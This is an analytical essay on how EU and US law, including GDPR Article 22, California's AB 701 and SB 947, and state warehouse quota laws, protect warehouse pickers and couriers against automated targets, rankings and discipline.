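A picker who handles 200 units an hour gets about 1,600 instructions in an eight-hour shift. Few of them affect her significantly alone, but together they determine how far she walks, how much she lifts and whether she meets her target rate. Article 22 of the GDPR is designed for a single decision with a large effect, so she may have no right to human review until the instructions lead to a warning or dismissal. The reviewer may then check only whether the system recorded her rate correctly, not whether the target was reasonable.

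The same applies when an employer raises the work rate for everyone. An increase from 250 to 300 units an hour means each picker handles 400 more units in an eight-hour shift. The extra work may injure a picker's back, but the increase isn't a decision about her in particular, and having a correct record doesn't protect her from a rate that is too high.

Courts have begun to narrow this gap. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's argument that automatically allocating rides did not significantly affect drivers. The appeal rulings two years later recognised drivers' right to meaningful information about systems used for matching, fraud detection and pricing, according to IViR's *Discussion event*. That right applied only to decisions covered by Article 22, as Metikoš (2023) notes, so the court must have treated some routine decisions as significant. The Foodinho decision supports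 the same conclusion for delivery orders. In a Dutch collective action, WIE International, a foundation representing drivers, now argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation are themselves unlawful under Article 22.

These cases all involve platforms, where the next order directly affects a worker's earnings. An hourly-paid picker earns the same whichever aisle the software sends her to, so she would find it harder to show that a decision significantly affects her. She might succeed if she could prove that the software kept giving her the heaviest work.

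The table gives the likely position for some typical decisions under the three EU laws, once all of them apply.

| Decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | AI Act oversight duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule sends a picker to a distant shelf | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| AI rates a picker as slow and her manager decides to dismiss her | Covered if the manager's role is only a token one | Not covered | Covered |
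| Software closes a courier's account | Covered | Prohibited, as a person has to decide | Covered if the software counts as AI |
| A low score gives a courier fewer orders | Covered if the effect is significant | Covered | Covered if the software counts as AI |

Extending individual review to every instruction would be impractical. At a minute each, one picker's 1,600 instructions would take almost 27 hours. It would make more sense to review the rule behind them, such as the rate or how the software shares out heavy items. The directive's evaluation every two years does roughly this for platforms, and a works council or safety inspector could do it for a warehouse.

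Gaudio argues that trade unions are better placed than individual workers to bring such cases. A picker has only her own records, so she can't see, for instance, that the software gives older colleagues fewer breaks between heavy lifts, and she may not know that anyone has broken the law. A union can compare hundreds of workers' records and spread the cost of a lawsuit. It can also use a case to negotiate over the rate itself, which an individual appeal against a warning rarely allows.

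## United States law on quotas, discipline and human review

Several American states regulate the pace of warehouse work directly, which the three EU laws barely do. California passed the first of these laws, AB 701, in 2021, and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act took effect in June 2023. Both laws require employers to tell workers their targets and bar employers from enforcing targets that conflict with certain other rights, but neither requires employers to explain their software.

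AB 701 defines a *quota* as a required speed, number of tasks or amount of material within a set time, if a worker may be penalized for missing it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* gives examples such as processing 200 packages an hour and clearing everything off a moving conveyor belt. The law applies to employers with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, and it can cover agency staff.

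The statute, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021), requires employers to give new workers a written description of each quota and the possible penalties for missing it. Employers may not punish workers for missing a quota that they have not disclosed, or one that leaves too little time to take breaks or follow safety rules. They also may not require a quota that prevents workers from using the toilet, including a reasonable time to walk there. Any action a worker takes to comply with safety law counts as productive time, so a packer who waits while a technician locks out a jammed conveyor should not lose those minutes from her rate. This gives her one less reason to reach into the machine herself.

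The New York State Senate's *Protection from quotas* makes quotas unenforceable if they interfere with breaks or toilet visits, but its list does not include quotas that conflict with safety rules. New York is stricter about disclosure. The Senate's *Quotas* requires an employer to give a worker the relevant quota each time it disciplines her, and an updated description within two business days of any change.

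### Questioning a pace without seeing the software

Workers can also demand their own speed data for the previous 90 days. A California worker must believe that a quota made her miss a break or violate a safety rule, while a New York worker need only believe that her employer disciplined her for missing a quota. The New York State Senate's *Right to request* also entitles her to combined figures for similar workers at the same site.

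With this information, a worker can show that a quota is too high without knowing how the employer chose it. Suppose a picker has to handle 2,000 units in eight paid hours, or 250 an hour. Two ten-minute rest breaks and 15 minutes for the toilet leave 445 minutes, so she needs to pick about 270 an hour. If her data show that she averages 260 while working, she will finish with about 1,928 units and miss a quota she would have met by working through her breaks. The California guidance treats a quota as unlawful if it is so high that workers who take their breaks will miss it.

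Her employer could reply that she is slow, and that faster pickers meet the quota and still take their breaks. The combined figures from New York would help to test this, but they could mislead because colleagues may be reaching 2,000 by skipping breaks. She would also need to know how long her colleagues' breaks were.

These laws give a worker no way to challenge an exhausting pace if it leaves time for breaks and complies with safety rules. They also don't require employers to keep speed data. An employer without such data has nothing to provide, though it would struggle to enforce a precise quota.

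Both states presume retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of her first request for data that year, unless the employer can show otherwise. This protection matters because the worker most likely to ask is already behind on her quota.

### Amazon's argument that it has no fixed quotas

In May 2024, California cited Amazon for failing to give workers written notice of quotas at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024) reports a fine of $5,901,700 for 59,017 violations, or $100 each. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that nearly 3,000 workers were affected, an average of about 20 violations and $2,000 in fines per worker.

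Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas. According to Fortune (2024), it said that it judged workers over a long period against the rest of their site, and that they could check their own performance at any time. Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower answered that this "peer-to-peer system" was the kind of arrangement the law was meant to prevent. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* describes a worker whom managers wrote up for missing the target by one point, although she did not know what the target was.

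The law refers to a "specified productivity speed", and there are arguments on both sides about whether that covers an employer that warns its slowest 5% of workers. Such an employer has not specified a speed in advance. The cut-off might be 238 units an hour one week and 245 the next, and nobody knows the number until the week is over. But a worker can still be disciplined for falling below it, and she has even less chance to plan her work than under a fixed quota, because she can see that she picked 240 units an hour but not whether that is enough. Some workers will also always be in the slowest 5%, however fast everyone works.

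Amazon appealed. García-Brower told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that her office would defend the citations, and in June 2024 the appeal was awaiting a hearing. A win for the state would not necessarily slow the pace of work, because the citations concern missing notices. Amazon could comply by putting a quota in writing, provided the quota left time for breaks and safety.

Connecticut has since addressed the argument in its own law, which counts ranking a worker against her colleagues as a quota and bars employers from setting quotas based solely on such rankings, according to National Law Review's *Attention Connecticut Warehouse Employers* (2026). The state also bans quotas that measure output over less than a working day, so one bad hour can't by itself put a worker below the standard.

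### Quota laws in other states

According to Legal 500's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* (2026), seven states have passed warehouse quota laws: California, New York, Connecticut, Minnesota, Washington, Oregon and Rhode Island. The table compares four of them.

| | California | New York | Connecticut | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2022 | June 2023 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
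| Worker can get colleagues' combined data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employer's deadline for supplying data | 21 days | 14 days | 10 days | 21 days |
| Worker can sue under the quota law | Yes, for a court order | No | Yes | Yes, for a court order |

Insurance Journal's *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From 'Unreasonable Quotas' Goes Into Effect* (2023) reports New York's position on lawsuits, and Seyfarth's *Productivity Quotas For Warehouse Employees Under The Microscope* (2026) reports Connecticut's deadline. The deadlines matter most to workers facing dismissal, because data that arrive three weeks after a disciplinary meeting are little help to them.

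### California's law on automated discipline

Quota laws regulate the targets set for workers. A newer California law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

If the employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a person has to corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used.

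The law covers software that uses methods such as machine learning or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a person's judgement. It excludes calculators and databases. A warehouse management system that only divides units by hours may therefore not be covered, while one that ranks pickers or recommends warnings probably is. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for simple counts.

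SB 947 is much narrower than SB 7, a bill also known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including job assignments, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). In most cases employers would also have had to notify people before using a system. A picker could therefore have learned that software was assigning her tasks, whereas under SB 947 she learns about the software only if it contributes to a decision to punish her.

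Legislators cut the new bill further before passing it. They removed workers' right to sue for damages and replaced a copy of the last 12 months of a worker's data with a description of that data, according to the successive versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

### A picker dismissed for a low rate

For example, a California picker might have a target of 200 units an hour. Over four 40-hour weeks she picks 29,600 units, an average of 185 an hour, and the software recommends dismissing her. But she spent 14 of those hours held up by broken conveyors or clearing empty totes. Over the remaining 146 hours she averaged about 203, which meets the target.

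Her manager can't just approve the recommendation, because somebody has to corroborate it. But SB 947 allows the reviewer to use the same data that the system used. If the reviewer opens the scan log, he will find 29,600 units in 160 hours and can confirm the average of 185 an hour. The stoppages will still look like idleness to him.

To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to check maintenance records, compare the picker with those beside her or ask her what happened. The statute lists witness interviews and supervisors' evaluations among the evidence he may use, but doesn't require him to consult any of it or talk to her. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court counted the lack of contact with drivers against the company.

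Some errors are easier to catch than others. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence when she was on legally protected leave. Her personnel file would show the leave, but a picker's file would not show a broken conveyor unless a manager had recorded it.

If the reviewer discovers the 14 hours, the employer must disregard the recommendation, though it could still dismiss her on other grounds, such as a supervisor's poor evaluation. If he misses them, she loses her job and receives the notice. In it, the employer must tell her that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, whom she can contact, and that it may not retaliate. The employer does not have to include her rate, the target or the period measured.

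She can then ask for the description of her data, for which the law sets no deadline. The employer's lawyers might accept "an average of 185 units an hour over four weeks" as sufficient, but that would not reveal the mistake. Hourly figures would let her match the gaps to the breakdowns. The older AB 701 may help her more. If she believes that the quota made her miss breaks or violate safety rules, she can require the employer to provide 90 days of her actual speed data within 21 days, even after her dismissal.

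Proving that the data were wrong doesn't automatically get her job back, because SB 947 contains no right of appeal to the employer. She can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and order temporary relief. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. It might succeed by producing the reviewer's check of the scan log. A court would then have to decide whether checking a misleading number against the same misleading data counts as corroboration. Given the statute's purpose, I think it should count for little, but the text allows the employer's reading.

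### Weak points in SB 947

The law does not define "primarily". An employer could add two lines from a manager to each automated recommendation and claim that it relied mainly on the manager. It would then not have to notify the worker, who might never find out that software was involved. The burden of proof helps only after somebody has discovered the system. A regulator could check how often managers depart from the software's recommendations. If they hardly ever do, the employer would have trouble arguing that the software was a minor influence.

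The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than three days' pay for someone earning $22 an hour, but officials who sue can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. A dismissed picker has little direct recourse under the law if no official takes up her case. Another California statute, the Private Attorneys General Act, lets employees sue for some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, and lawyers will probably try to use it for SB 947 violations.

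The law doesn't protect app-based drivers unless they can show that they are really employees. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) notes that legislators removed the protections for gig workers. An Amazon Flex driver who fails a selfie check therefore depends on Amazon's own appeal process, unlike a courier protected by the EU's Platform Work Directive.

Routes, staffing and task assignment are also largely outside SB 947, except that employers may not use an automated system to violate labour or safety law, a rule that is not limited to discipline. If software set a pace that forced pickers to miss their legal breaks, the employer could breach both SB 947 and AB 701.

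### The employers' case

A broad coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The best-known argument against such laws comes from Newsom's veto of SB 7. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Newsom also thought the bill's limits on customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers, and he wanted to see how forthcoming privacy regulations worked first.

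The complaint about notices is partly justified. A warehouse may use a dozen programs that affect somebody's work, and a worker who gets a dozen notices in her first week will probably read none of them. A notice that arrives with a warning is much more likely to be useful. SB 947 also exempts employers from similar notice requirements in most other state laws, though quota notices and privacy rules still apply.

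Human review can be fairly inexpensive. At the Amazon warehouse that issued about 13,000 disciplinary notices in a year, spending half an hour on each would take 6,500 hours, the work of a little over three full-time employees at a site with thousands of workers. Investigating what happened on the floor would take longer in difficult cases, but an employer could reduce the cost by issuing fewer notices.

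### Union contracts and the federal bill

A union can waive SB 947 if its contract does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. The statute doesn't define that last protection, so in principle a weak clause could be enough.

The Teamsters' national contract with the parcel company UPS contains a stronger rule. UPS may not dismiss a driver based solely on GPS or similar tracking data, except for dishonesty. For other offences it needs direct observation or other corroborating evidence, so a second review of the same tracking data would not be enough. A driver can also challenge a dismissal through the grievance procedure, which SB 947 does not offer. Under the dishonesty exception, however, UPS could still dismiss a driver who made false entries like those of the Indian delivery agents based on tracking data alone.

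The International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, negotiated a master contract for East and Gulf Coast ports that bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. The union wanted the ban to protect jobs, but the ban also keeps people in a position to intervene. They may not intervene well, though, if their skills have deteriorated from lack of use, as Bainbridge warned.

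Most American warehouse workers have no union contract, and most states have no quota law. A picker in Indiana or Texas without a union contract has to rely on her employer to disclose her quota. A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, has been dormant in the Senate's HELP Committee since July 2025, according to Legal 500. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
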